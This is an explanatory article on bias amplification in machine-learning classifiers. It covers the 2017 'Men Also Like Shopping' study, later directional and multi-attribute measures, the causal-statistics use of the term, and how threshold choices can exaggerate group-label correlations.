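# Bias amplification in trained models and confounding in training data

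## What it means for a model to amplify bias

Bias amplification is the tendency of a machine-learning model to exaggerate an association in its training data. The usual examples involve social groups. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) gave the first well-known demonstration. Men were 33% of the people cooking in the training photographs, but on new photographs they were only 16% of the people the model put in that role. The new photographs came from the same collection, so there is little reason to think that the share of male cooks in them was really lower.

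(The paper's abstract quotes 33% and 68% for the same case. Those figures appear to be the distance between the women's share and the men's, roughly 66 against 33 in the training data and 84 against 16 in the predictions.)

### Learning from labelled examples

A model of this kind is a mathematical function with many adjustable values. Developers feed it examples, each paired with a human annotator's answer, and a training procedure adjusts the values to move the model's output closer to that answer. After many thousands of adjustments, the model can produce answers for pictures outside the training set. Because nobody writes a rule for what cooking looks like, the model can come to rely on anything in the pictures that helps reduce its error. That includes pans and stoves, but also the apparent gender of the person at the stove if most cooks in the data are women.

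The *label* is the answer the model learns to predict, here "cooking". A *protected attribute* is a group property, such as gender or race, whose influence on the prediction is in question. Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* that most annotations of these attributes in image collections record how an annotator perceived someone, and that earlier work treated gender as binary. Both limits apply to Zhao and colleagues' study and to most of the experiments that followed it.

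The *base rate* of a label or a group is how common it is in the data overall. A *hard prediction* is a yes or no. Many models first produce a probability, such as 0.7 for "cooking", and developers set a threshold, often 0.5, above which it counts as a yes. Researchers usually measure amplification from the hard predictions, by counting how many people end up with each label.

Dehdashtian and colleagues call "bias" an overloaded term. Research on amplification mostly uses it in a purely statistical sense, to mean that a label and a protected attribute occur together more often than they would if they were unrelated. The term *dataset bias* covers this association whether it comes from real differences in who cooks, the habits of people who upload photographs, or the way annotators describe the images.

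### The activities and the objects

Zhao and colleagues used two image collections. The first was imSitu, which, according to the Allen Institute for AI's *About imSitu*, holds 126,102 images under 504 verbs. Each annotation records the activity, the participants and the role that each one plays. For an image of cooking, for example, an annotator labels the "agent", the one who cooks, as "man" or "woman". Zhao and colleagues dropped the many verbs that have little to do with people, such as "wagging", and kept 212 verbs and roughly 60,000 images.

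The second collection is COCO, for which Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014, *Microsoft COCO*) gathered 328,000 images of everyday scenes and labelled 2.5 million instances of common objects in them. The labels do not distinguish men from women, so Zhao and colleagues inferred gender from the five captions that accompany each image. A single mention of "man" or "woman" was enough, and they discarded images whose captions mentioned both. They kept the 66 kinds of object that appear often enough alongside people.

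"Men Also Like Shopping" compares men's share of the people appearing with each verb and object in the training data with their share in the model's predictions. On average, the existing skew grew by 5 percentage points for verbs in imSitu and 3.6 points for objects in COCO. The shift for cooking was 17 points, well above average. The model amplified the skew for about 46% of the verbs and 66% of the objects. Amplification was stronger among labels with at least a 70% majority of one gender, averaging 7.2 points for verbs and 8.1 for objects. Men were 88% of the people "tuning" something in the training data and 100% in the predictions, while their share of the people "serving" fell from 40% to 12%.

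The model in this experiment predicted the person's gender as well as the label. It was a conditional random field, a type of model that scores whole combinations of answers (cooking, woman, spatula) and picks the one with the highest score. This design is meant to exploit correlations. If the activity is cooking, "spatula" becomes a safer guess for a barely visible object, and "woman" becomes a safer guess for the person's gender.

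The 16% therefore mixes two kinds of mistake, which the figure alone cannot separate. The model may have labeled a man at a stove as a woman, or it may have labeled a woman doing something else as a cook. The people mislabeled would probably mind these mistakes for different reasons.

Most later work takes the attribute from the annotations and has the model predict only the label. For example, *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) studies automated scoring of students' work, where the label is whether a student gets a high score and the attribute is whether the student is an English learner. It describes bias as amplified when the gap between the two groups' high-score rates is wider in the model's output than in the labelled data.

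### Eighty photographs

*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) illustrates the definition with a small example of 80 photographs, 40 of women and 40 of men. Thirty of the women and 10 of the men are painting. The base rate of painting is therefore 50%, but the rate is 75% among the women and 25% among the men. The dataset bias is this gap of 50 percentage points.

Now train a model to predict "painting" and try it on 80 fresh photographs with the same make-up. Three possible outcomes, with invented numbers:

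| | Women predicted to be painting | Men predicted to be painting | Gap | Change from the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that copies the association | 30 of 40 (75%) | 10 of 40 (25%) | 50 points | 0 |
| Model that strengthens it | 36 of 40 (90%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 80 points | +30 |
| Model that weakens it | 24 of 40 (60%) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 20 points | −30 |

Only the second model amplifies bias. All three predict painting for exactly 40 of the 80 people, so a developer who checked only the overall rate would find nothing wrong with any of them. The sign convention in the last column is the one that Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, spell out: zero means that the predictions are exactly as biased as the labels, a positive value means amplification, and a negative value means that the model dampens the bias. (There are several ways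 to turn such gaps into a single score, and they can disagree.)

A model can also reverse the bias and predict painting more often for men than for women. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares language models with real-world data, counts reversals separately from amplification and dampening, and finds many cases of both amplification and reversal. Zhao and colleagues instead compare a model with its training set, so "amplified" has a slightly different meaning in their work.

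A model can score zero and still make many mistakes. The first model in the table could miss five women who are painting and wrongly pick five who are not, and its row would look the same. But a model that gets every photograph right must reproduce the 75% and the 25%, so it cannot amplify bias. Wang and Russakovsky consider this an advantage of the notion of bias amplification. By contrast, any model that met demographic parity, a fairness standard that requires equal prediction rates in both groups, would have to get at least 20 of these 80 photographs wrong.

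### Inherited bias and unequal errors

The copying model is still biased in the sense that it links painting to women, but it has *inherited* the association without adding to it. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the labels represent. A correct count does little harm if the photographs really do show 30 women painting, but if the labels reflect a past injustice, a model that copies them accurately will reproduce that injustice.

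Wang and Russakovsky illustrate this with COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They compared two racial groups and found amplification close to zero at almost every threshold. But at all realistic thresholds, the groups had very different *false positive rates*, the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool had classed as high risk. Training labels in this field typically come from arrest records, which reflect policing as well as crime. As they note, one could argue that a model in this setting is unfair precisely because it shows no amplification.

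COMPAS shows unequal error rates without amplification. The painting example shows that two models can also have the same accuracy gap but opposite effects on an association. Suppose a model is right about all 40 men and wrong about five of the 40 women. If it wrongly labels five women as painting, the share of women labeled as painting rises from 75% to 87.5%. If it instead misses five women who are painting, the share falls to 62.5%. Accuracy is 100% for men and 87.5% for women in both cases, so the accuracy gap is identical, but the first model strengthens the association between women and painting while the second weakens it.

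The two groups' false positive rates differ only in the first version, and their rates of correctly identified painters differ only in the second, so neither measure alone captures both over-prediction and under-prediction. Wang and Russakovsky want a measure that does, partly for a moral reason. Over-predicting that women cook repeats an existing stereotype, and they hold that this error does more harm than the same error made about men. Someone who rejects that judgement about people and history will see less reason to treat amplification differently from other patterns of error.

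### The same name in causal statistics

Epidemiologists and economists use "bias amplification" in a different sense. They estimate how strongly a treatment affects an outcome, and "bias" is the difference between their estimate and the true effect. A common source of bias is a *confounder*, a third variable that influences both treatment and outcome and so makes them correlate even where neither causes the other. The standard remedy is to adjust for other variables, for instance by comparing only people who share the same value. *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates* (Pearl, 2012) analyses a class of variables for which this adjustment increases the bias.

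The clearest members of the class are *instrumental variables*, which affect who gets the treatment but have no other connection to the outcome. Suppose an unmeasured confounder influences the treatment with strength $c_1$ and the outcome with strength $c_2$, and an instrument influences the treatment with strength $c_3$. In Pearl's linear model, with all variables on a common scale, the unadjusted estimate is off by $c_1c_2$. After adjustment for the instrument it is off by

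$$\frac{c_1c_2}{1-c_3^2}.$$

With $c_3 = 0.8$ the error nearly triples. This happens because people differ in treatment partly because of the instrument, which adds no bias, and partly because of the confounder. Holding the instrument fixed removes the differences it causes, so the confounder accounts for a larger share of those that remain.

Labrecque, Poole and Stang (2025), in *The exposure potential restriction rule revisited*, simulated a case in which men cannot receive the exposure and sex does not otherwise affect the disease. The exposure actually multiplied the risk by 1.30. With a confounder left uncontrolled, the estimate was 1.45, and adjusting for sex raised it to 1.67.

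A search for "bias amplification" turns up both work on classifiers that overstate stereotypes and a causal literature that doesn't involve such classifiers. Wang and Russakovsky mention the shared name and set the causal literature aside as largely distinct.

### Is the bias only in the data?

Amplification matters, whatever its size, because it bears on a dispute about where bias comes from. In June 2020 a tool that sharpens blurry photographs turned a pixelated but recognisable image of Barack Obama into a white man's face. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, explained on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said the tool had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, objected that harms can't be reduced to dataset bias.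 Another reply, recounted in The Gradient, an online magazine on AI research, was that systems had repeatedly been seen to amplify bias even when the data had little of it.

LeCun's full position was more careful than the first tweet. He listed the model's architecture and its objective function (the quantity that training minimises) among the causes of societal bias, but held that data had become the main cause now that models learn their own features from raw input. He wrote that choosing one standard architecture over another will not make a system intrinsically biased towards certain types of people.

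That last claim may well be true, and amplification is compatible with it. A training procedure can enlarge an association without favouring any group, because the direction of the association comes from the data. Hall and colleagues' experiment is good evidence for this because its groups had no social meaning. An image's group depended only on whether the researchers had inverted the picture. When the label and the inversion were partly correlated, the models consistently amplified the correlation. Even when the strength of that correlation was fixed, the amount of amplification changed with the network's depth, its width and its *weight decay*, a setting that keeps the model's adjustable values small. The weight decay that amplified least did not give the best accuracy, so a developer who tunes for accuracy alone is also making a choice about bias, knowingly or not.

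Hooker (2021) concludes in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"* that if design choices affect harm, changing them can help reduce it, often with less work than comprehensive data collection.

Whoever trained a model that amplifies bias is not necessarily to blame. In *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2025) separates the question of where in a system the bias lies from the question of who, if anyone, is responsible for it, which the Twitter dispute conflated. Her example of bias outside the data is the algorithm that assigned British school-leavers their grades in 2020, after the pandemic had cancelled the exams. It tied students so closely to their school's past results that nobody at a school without a previous top grade could receive one. The records were complete and fairly sound as records go, and Stinson locates the fault in how the model used them. Responsibility then depends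 on what the builders knew or should have known. Stinson considers people negligent if they are unaware of a risk they should have seen, and since 2017 it has been harder for developers to say that they could not have known about amplification.

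## Measuring amplification by counting predictions

A developer can check whether a model amplifies bias by comparing how often a label and a group appear together in the training data with how often they appear together in the model's predictions. Measures based on this comparison are called *co-occurrence measures*. Zhao and colleagues introduced the first one in 2017, and most later ones are attempts to fix it.

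### The original measure

Write $c(t,a)$ for the number of images in which label $t$ appears with a person from group $a$. The *bias score* is that group's share of everyone who appears with the label:

$$b(t,a)=\frac{c(t,a)}{\sum_{a'}c(t,a')}$$

For cooking in imSitu, the women's bias score is 0.66 in the training data and 0.84 in the model's predictions, so the amplification is 0.18. The score for a whole dataset averages such differences over all labels:

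$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{a}\;\sum_{t\,:\,b_{\text{train}}(t,a)>1/|\mathcal A|}\big[b_{\text{pred}}(t,a)-b_{\text{train}}(t,a)\big]$$

Here $|\mathcal T|$ is the number of labels and $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of groups. The second sum includes only groups that hold more than an equal share of the label, which means more than half when there are two groups.

If imSitu had only the verbs "cooking", "tuning" and "serving", the average amplification would be 0.194, far above the 0.050 for the full set of verbs. "Cooking" adds 0.18. "Tuning" adds 0.122, because men's share rises from 0.878 to 1. For "serving", the measure uses the women's share, which rises by 0.280 because men's share falls from 0.402 to 0.122.

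A developer can compute the measure from just the training labels and the model's output, without anyone having to label the new photographs. Doing so requires assuming that the new photographs resemble the training set.

### What the original measure gets wrong

Wang and Russakovsky found three faults in this formula. One is that it looks only at positive correlations, the groups that hold more than an equal share of a label. They show the consequence with an invented dataset of three groups:

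| Group | People | People with the label | People the model gives the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 30 |

Group 1 makes up 40 of the 70 people with the label, or 57%. The measure counts only this group, because no other group's share is above one third. Group 1 also makes up 40 of the 70 people predicted to have the label, so the measured amplification is zero. However, the model predicts the label for no one in group 2, where it was rare, and for everyone in group 3, where it was common.

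Even with two groups, models that make the same number of mistakes, all in the direction of the existing skew, can get very different scores. Without group 3, a model that wrongly removes the label from the ten people in group 2 scores $40/40-40/50=0.2$, while a model that wrongly adds it to the ten unlabelled people in group 1 scores $50/60-40/50\approx0.033$.

The formula also ignores base rates, and this fault matters more in practice. COCO has about 2.5 times as many images of men as of women. Men are 56% of the people pictured with an oven, so the measure classes ovens as a male object. But men appear with ovens less often than their numbers would predict. Images of a man with an oven make up 0.0103 of the collection, and would make up 0.0129 if ovens were independent of gender. Wang and Russakovsky found that men's share of ovens was another 10 percentage points lower in the predictions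 Zhao and colleagues had released. The measure records this as −0.10, a reduction in bias, although the model had strengthened the association between ovens and women.

The measure gets the direction of the bias wrong whenever a group's share of a label lies between an equal share and the group's share of the whole dataset. In COCO, that range is from 50% to roughly 70% men. Zhao and colleagues report that 86.6% of the objects had a male share above 50%, but only 37.9% had a male share of at least 70%. The direction is therefore probably wrong for nearly half of the objects, and the finding that 66% of COCO's objects showed amplification depends on those directions.

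The measure's remaining fault is that it merges two directions of influence. Men's share of the people with keyboards rose from 0.70 in the training data to 0.83 in the predictions, one of the larger shifts in the 2017 study. The model may have predicted a keyboard because the person was a man, or predicted a man because there was a keyboard. Wang and Russakovsky separated the two by using the true labels. The model under-predicted keyboards for men, finding them in 0.20% of the images of men when they appear in 0.32%. Among images that contain a keyboard, however, it labelled 78% of the people as men when 70% were. The fault therefore lay in the gender predictor, and a developer who tried to fix the object detector would have wasted the effort.

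### Directional bias amplification

Their replacement gives two scores. *Attribute-to-label* amplification ($A\to T$) measures how far a person's group shifts the predicted label. *Label-to-attribute* amplification ($T\to A$) measures how far the label shifts the predicted group. (The arrow marks the direction of the comparison, and they do not mean it as a claim about causes.) Both scores use the same formula:

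$$\text{BiasAmp}_{\to}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A||\mathcal T|}\sum_{a,t}\Big[y_{at}\Delta_{at}+(1-y_{at})(-\Delta_{at})\Big]$$

$$y_{at}=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }P(T_t=1\mid A_a=1)>P(T_t=1)\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$\Delta_{at}=\begin{cases}P(\hat T_t=1\mid A_a=1)-P(T_t=1\mid A_a=1)&\text{for }A\to T\\P(\hat A_a=1\mid T_t=1)-P(A_a=1\mid T_t=1)&\text{for }T\to A\end{cases}$$

$A_a=1$ means that the person belongs to group $a$, $T_t=1$ means that label $t$ applies, and a hat marks a prediction. The switch $y_{at}$ is 1 when the label is more common in the group than in the dataset as a whole, so it is 0 for ovens and men. The switch comes from the training data, while the rates in $\Delta_{at}$ come from the test set. When the training association is negative, the formula flips the sign of the change, so making a rare pairing rarer also counts as amplification.

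Take the 80 photographs from the painting example, with 30 of 40 women and 10 of 40 men painting. Suppose a model labels 36 of the women as painting and gets every man right. Painting is more common among the women (0.75) than in the dataset as a whole (0.50), so $y=1$ for women, and their $\Delta$ is $0.90-0.75=0.15$. It is less common among the men (0.25), so $y=0$ for men, and their $\Delta$ is zero. The attribute-to-label score is

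$$\frac{0.15+0}{2}=0.075.$$

If the model also missed six of the ten men who are painting, the men's rate would fall by 0.15. The formula counts this fall as +0.15, so the score doubles to 0.15. With two groups and one label, the score is half the change in the gap between the groups' rates, if the training data contain an association between group and label.

*BRIDGE the Gap* omits the halving and splits the change in the gap by type of error. Amplification there comes from the model giving other students high scores they did not earn and not giving English learners high scores they did earn.

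The label-to-attribute score requires a model that also predicts gender. If 30 of the 40 people who are painting are women and the model labels 34 of the 40 as women, the women's share rises from 0.75 to 0.85 and the score is 0.10. This score is not comparable with an attribute-to-label score. Wang and Russakovsky advise comparing values only within one direction and on one dataset.

They tested the separation by hiding the people. They trained an image model on COCO three times over: on the original photographs, with visual noise over each person, and with each person fully masked. The figures are means over five training runs, with 95% confidence intervals:

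| Measure | Original | Noise over the person | Person fully masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 measure | 0.0101 ± 0.0040 | 0.0141 ± 0.0080 | 0.0193 ± 0.0055 |
| Attribute-to-label | 0.0009 ± 0.0017 | −0.0042 ± 0.0014 | −0.0051 ± 0.0019 |
| Label-to-attribute | 0.0267 ± 0.0127 | 0.0425 ± 0.0089 | 0.0491 ± 0.0092 |

Hiding the people seems to make the bias worse by the 2017 measure, and the directional scores show why. With the person hidden, gender can hardly influence which objects the model predicts, so attribute-to-label amplification falls. But the model then has to guess gender from the surrounding objects, so label-to-attribute amplification rises.

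In the first column, the average attribute-to-label score on ordinary COCO photographs is indistinguishable from zero. Most people who worry about amplification probably have this direction in mind, where a woman in the picture makes the model more likely to predict "oven". In *Men Also Do Laundry*, Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2022) suggest that the score is low because people in COCO's everyday scenes are often small or off to one side, which makes their gender harder to detect. Attribute-to-label amplification rose with the size of the person in the image, with a correlation of 0.89.

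An average can also be near zero because large changes in opposite directions cancel out. In the breakdown by object, the attribute-to-label score was +1.5 points for hot dogs and −1.4 for sports balls.

The distinction matters for remedies because a model that never predicts gender has no label-to-attribute amplification. Wang and Russakovsky think few applications have a good reason to predict it. They also found that Equalizer, a captioning model designed to get gendered words right, corrected "man" to "woman" in some captions but introduced new gender-linked errors in the rest of the sentence. For some objects, reducing amplification in one direction had increased it in the other.

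### The threshold result

On the test photographs, the 2017 measure gives an amplification of 0.040 for the released COCO predictions, slightly more than the 0.036 on the development photographs. Wang and Russakovsky noticed that the model labelled 75.6% of the people as men when 71.2% were. Using a separate set of images, they chose a new threshold for "man" so that the model predicted men about as often as they occur. This reduced measured amplification to 0.001, while the correction method that Zhao and colleagues had designed to reduce amplification lowered it only to 0.021.

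A rough calculation shows how a single setting could matter so much. Suppose the model's excess of 4.4 points of "man" predictions were spread evenly over all 66 objects, with no stereotype about any of them. The 86.6% of objects that the measure counts as male would each gain 4.4 points, and the rest would each lose 4.4. The average would be a gain of 3.2 points, which is most of the 0.040 (4.0 points).

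The COCO half of the original finding is therefore weaker than it looked. The average reflects the gender predictor's general lean towards "man" more than exaggerated associations between gender and objects such as keyboards or snowboards. The skew was still a real property of the model's output, and anyone who used the model with its default threshold would have received skewed predictions. The figure of 0.001 also doesn't show that every association was back at its training level, because it is a signed average, in which increases and decreases cancel, and the formula behind it gets the direction wrong for many objects.

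The threshold result also concerns only COCO, while the cooking example comes from imSitu. The best evidence for imSitu comes from *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization* (Jia, Meng and colleagues, 2020), which used the same kind of model. A model that gives "woman cooking" a probability of 0.55 and "man cooking" 0.45 must still pick one, and always picking the likelier answer could produce amplification by itself. The paper therefore compared counts of the top answers with sums of the probabilities. Average amplification was 0.097 in the top answers and 0.032 in the probabilities. The 0.097 is about twice what Zhao and colleagues had reported for imSitu, despite the similar set-up. The gender ratio differed from the training ratio by more than 5 points for 173 activities in the top answers and 109 in the probabilities.

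Jia and colleagues then adjusted the probabilities until the average amplification in them was close to zero. Amplification in the top answers fell too, but only to 0.067. Both comparisons suggest that about two thirds of the effect on imSitu arose from selecting a single answer, and that the other third was already in the probabilities.

### Combinations of labels

*Men Also Do Laundry* is mainly about combinations of labels, which both the 2017 measure and the directional one leave out because they take labels one at a time. (Its first author is Dora Zhao, not the Jieyu Zhao of the 2017 study.) In COCO, 78.8% of images have more than one label. In imSitu, "unloading" and "indoors" each skew male, but the combination skews female, because the men are mostly unloading packages outdoors while the women are unloading laundry or dishes in the house. A model can learn the combination's association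 with women even though each label on its own is associated with men.

The *multi-attribute* measure (the paper calls labels "attributes") replaces the single label $t$ with every set of labels $m$ that occurs with the group in both the training and the test data. It also takes the absolute value of each change before averaging, and it reports the variance so a developer can see whether a few combinations account for most of the change.

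Dora Zhao and colleagues altered a collection of handwritten digits to show what single-label measures can miss. They assigned half of the digits to an arbitrary group and used white pixels in three corners of the image as the labels. Each pixel alone occurred equally often with both groups, but 80% of the images with both the top-left and bottom-left pixels white belonged to one group. In the trained model's predictions, that share rose to 92%, and for another pair of pixels it rose from 80% to 99%, yet all the single-label measures were zero.

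They took absolute values because changes of opposite sign cancel. In one run, one pixel's score moved by +0.61 and another's by −0.60, and the 2017 measure came out at about zero. But the absolute value creates a problem of its own. In the directional version, each term of the sum is

$$y_{am}|\Delta_{am}|+(1-y_{am})|-\Delta_{am}|=|\Delta_{am}|,$$

and the switch that recorded the direction of the bias has dropped out. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, use this algebra to show that the measure cannot tell amplification from reduction.

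They also give a real example, a decision tree trained on the records behind COMPAS to predict both race and reoffending from a person's age and criminal history. Of the people who had reoffended, 67% were African-American, and the tree predicted 58%. Of those who had not, 47% were white, and the tree predicted 40%. Both associations were weaker in the tree's predictions. The directional measure gives −0.078 and the multi-attribute measure gives +0.078.

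*Men Also Do Laundry* acknowledges that its absolute score does not distinguish amplification from reduction, but argues that a reduction is not always welcome. Women are 52% of the people typing in imSitu, and a model that under-predicts women typing could reinforce a stereotype by leaving them out. Treating any distance from zero as bad is defensible, but it makes "amplification" a misleading name for the score. On a version of COCO in which each single object was nearly balanced between men and women, the absolute score for combinations was 21.9 points and the signed score was −16.3, so most of the movement was away from the existing skews. The paper's suggestion to report both scores seems right, because the 21.9 alone would mislead readers.

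Rare combinations can also distort the measure, because it gives every combination equal weight. One that occurs in a handful of photographs counts as much as one that occurs in thousands, and a single prediction can greatly change a small group's share. Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025) report in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* that existing measures fail when subgroups are very unequal in size or when the test data differ from the training data. They propose a measure that avoids the second problem by using only the test data.

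### When there is no bias to amplify

Under the 2017 and directional measures, amplification is a change relative to an existing association. A perfectly balanced dataset has no such association, so the direction of bias is undefined.

In a modified version of the painting example, 20 of the 40 women and 20 of the 40 men are painting. A model labels 30 women and 10 men as painting, creating a gap of 50 percentage points where there was none. The 2017 measure returns zero because neither group has more than half of the label, which leaves no terms to add. In the directional measure, $y=0$ for both groups because neither is associated with painting more than chance predicts. This reverses the sign of each group's change, from +0.25 to −0.25 for women and from −0.25 to +0.25 for men, so the score is again zero. This score would also be zero if the model had favoured the men.

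A single photograph can break the tie. The same predictions score +0.24 if one more woman in the dataset is painting, and −0.26 if one more man is painting instead. Wang and Russakovsky had the same problem when they tested a language model against equal rates for "he" and "she". They had to set the direction by hand, adding one ten-millionth to the rate of whichever pronoun matched the stereotype for each occupation.

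The problem also occurs with real data. Tokas and colleagues drew a balanced sample from the COMPAS records, with 874 people in each combination of race and reoffending. Their decision tree predicted that 65.5% of the white people and 54.2% of the African-American people would not reoffend, when the true figure was 50% for both. The directional score was exactly zero despite this 11-point gap.

The multi-attribute measure returned a positive number, 0.099, but this is not evidence of the gap either. The tree predicted "will not reoffend" too often for both races, by 15.5 points and 4.2 points, and 0.099 is the average of the two. A tree that predicted "will not reoffend" for 59.9% of each race would have had the same score and no gap. Measures based on *leakage* use a second model to guess the group from the first model's predictions. They need no existing direction, so they can still be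 used on balanced data.

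## Why the most accurate yes-or-no predictions can exaggerate a correlation

A model can amplify bias even if it has learned everything it can from its data. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives a simple example. In a set of photographs of female healthcare workers, two thirds are nurses and one third are doctors, and nothing in the photographs distinguishes one job from the other. The most accurate strategy is to predict "nurse" every time, which is right for 67% of the photographs but leaves no doctors in the predictions.

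Photographs usually contain some evidence of the correct answer, and the stronger it is, the less a model gains by defaulting to the more common answer. In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) derived how much the best possible predictions overpredict the more common answer for a given strength of evidence.

### The size of the overshoot

Suppose the true rate of the label, $p$, is at least one half. The derivation assumes that the model's input features follow bell curves and are independent of one another within each of two classes, people with the label and people without it. The classes differ only in the averages of those curves. The evidence from all the features then adds up to a single score, which averages 0 for people without the label and $D$ for people with it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes. $D$, the *Mahalanobis distance*, is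 the number of standard deviations between the two averages.

The most accurate classifier predicts "yes" wherever the label is more likely than not. If both answers were equally common, it would cut the scores at the midpoint, $D/2$. When "yes" is commoner, the cut moves by

$$\beta=-\frac{1}{D}\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is negative, so more people end up on the "yes" side. The amplification $B$ is the predicted rate minus the true rate:

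$$B=1-p-(1-p)\,\Phi\!\left(\beta+\frac D2\right)-p\,\Phi\!\left(\beta-\frac D2\right)$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The first $\Phi$ term is the share of people without the label who correctly get a "no", and the second is the share of people with the label whom the classifier misses. Weighted by class size, the two terms add up to the share of all people who get a "no".

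Take a true rate of 75% and classes two standard deviations apart. Then $\beta=-0.549$ and the cut lies at 0.451. The classifier rejects 67.4% of the people without the label and misses 6.1% of those with it, so its predicted rate is

$$1-0.25\times0.674-0.75\times0.061\approx0.786.$$

The most accurate classifier predicts "yes" for about 79% of people when the true figure is 75%. When the classes are only half a standard deviation apart, the cutoff moves to −1.947, far below the centre of even the "no" class, and the classifier predicts "yes" for about 99% of people.

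*BRIDGE the Gap* shows that the excess of the predicted rate over the true rate equals the share of people wrongly given the label minus the share wrongly denied it. In the first case, those shares are 8.2% and 4.5%, which leaves an excess of about 3.6 points. If $p$ is one half, then $\beta$ is zero, the two kinds of error balance, and the best classifier doesn't overshoot.

Leino and colleagues tested the formula on four public datasets, using a classifier built on the same assumptions. On a diabetes dataset with $p=0.66$ and $D=1.15$, the classifier overshot by 8 points, and the formula gives about 9. On a drug-consumption dataset, it overshot by 12 points. This result is weaker evidence for their claim because the classifier was right 75.6% of the time, while always predicting the more common answer would have been right 78% of the time. Since a more accurate classifier was possible,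 some of the overshoot may have been avoidable.

### The painting example again

The formula has no groups in it, but it applies within each group if the model can tell from the photograph which group a person belongs to. In the painting example, 75% of the women and 25% of the men are painting. For men the commoner answer is "not painting", so the same calculation pushes their rate down by as much as it pushes the women's rate up. The following figures assume that the evidence about painting is equally strong for both groups:

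| Distance between painters and non-painters | Women predicted to be painting | Men predicted to be painting | Gap (50 points in the data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 79% | 21% | 57 points |
| 1 standard deviation | 89% | 11% | 78 points |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 99% | 1% | 98 points |

This model was trained perfectly on unlimited data. It predicts painting for half of all the people, which is the correct share, so resetting one overall threshold would change nothing, even though that step removed nearly all the measured amplification on COCO.

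The same arithmetic can test an explanation of the cooking result. Suppose a model recognises cooking and has to guess the cook's gender, and 66% of cooks are women. The best guesses would be 84% women only if the evidence about gender were so weak that those guesses were right about 69% of the time. Gender is probably easier to see than that in most photographs, so making yes-or-no guesses is unlikely to account for the whole shift. This fits the estimate from Jia and colleagues' figures that about a third of the average effect on imSitu was already in the probabilities.

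### When the cut shrinks a gap

The table depends heavily on the assumption that the model can see the group. Without it, the model has to use one cut for everyone, and it makes errors at the same rates among women and men. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, explain what follows:

$$\text{predicted gap}=(\text{true positive rate}-\text{false positive rate})\times\text{true gap}$$

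The true positive rate is the share of painters the model labels as painting, and the false positive rate is the share of non-painters it labels as painting. At two standard deviations, the rates are 84% and 16%, so the 50-point gap shrinks to 34 points. At half a standard deviation, the rates are 60% and 40%, and the gap falls to 10 points. Weak evidence about the label can therefore produce almost complete separation or almost none, depending on how visible the group is. Attribute-to-label amplification on COCO also depended on how visible the person was.

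Yeste and Rosso tested a classifier that detects appeals to 19 human values, such as security or achievement, in news articles and party manifestos. In its predictions, differences between texts from different source languages shrank by about 40%, even with thresholds that matched how often annotators had applied each value. But with a threshold chosen for the best classification score, a 4.8-point difference between manifestos and news in appeals to excitement and novelty grew to 8.5 points.

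Amplification also depends on the base rates. The painting example favours amplification because one group's base rate is above one half and the other's is below. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proves that two groups with nearly the same average probability can still get opposite yes-or-no answers if their probabilities fall just on either side of the threshold. But groups with clearly different probabilities can all get the same answer if both are above it.

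Many labels, including most objects in COCO, are rare in every group. Suppose that 30% of women and 10% of men are painting, with classes one standard deviation apart. The best classifier predicts painting for 17% of the women and 1% of the men, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16. But if there are equally many women and men, women make up 96% of the predicted painters, compared with 75% of the actual painters. The same predictions would therefore count as strong amplification under the 2017 measure and as a small reduction under the directional measure.

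### The probabilities keep the true rate

If a model's probabilities are accurate, 60% of the women to whom it gives a probability of 0.6 are painting, and likewise for every other value. However weak the evidence, the probabilities therefore average 75% over all the women, which is the actual share who are painting. The excess appears only when the cut turns these probabilities into yes-or-no predictions, because every 0.6 then counts as a full "yes".

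This requires probabilities that are accurate within each group, not just overall. Yeste and Rosso adjusted their classifier's probabilities to match observed frequencies across the whole collection, but the averages still understated the differences between manifestos and news.

A developer could avoid the cut by drawing each answer at random, so that a woman with a probability of 0.6 gets a "yes" six times out of ten. Taori and Hashimoto state the guarantee formally. If the learned probabilities are within a distance $\delta$ of the true ones, the bias in randomly drawn answers is within $\delta$ of the bias in the data. No such guarantee exists for a model that always gives its likeliest answer. (Image generators and language models have settings that control how randomly they draw.)

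Random draws reduce accuracy, from 67% to 56% for the nurses and doctors. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, always picking the most likely answer maximizes accuracy for models that answer questions about images.

There is a cheaper way to restore the true rates. According to *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026), the most accurate classifier that knows a person's group cuts the probability at one half, and the best classifier under a fairness constraint can often be described as one that shifts this threshold by group. In the painting example with classes two standard deviations apart, a threshold of about 0.59 for women and 0.41 for men brings the predicted rates back to 75% and 25%. The accuracies compare as follows:

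| Distance between painters and non-painters | Cut at one half | Random draws | Separate cut for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 87.3% | 81.7% | 87.0% |
| 1 standard deviation | 77.7% | 68.9% | 75.4% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 75.1% | 64.2% | 68.8% |

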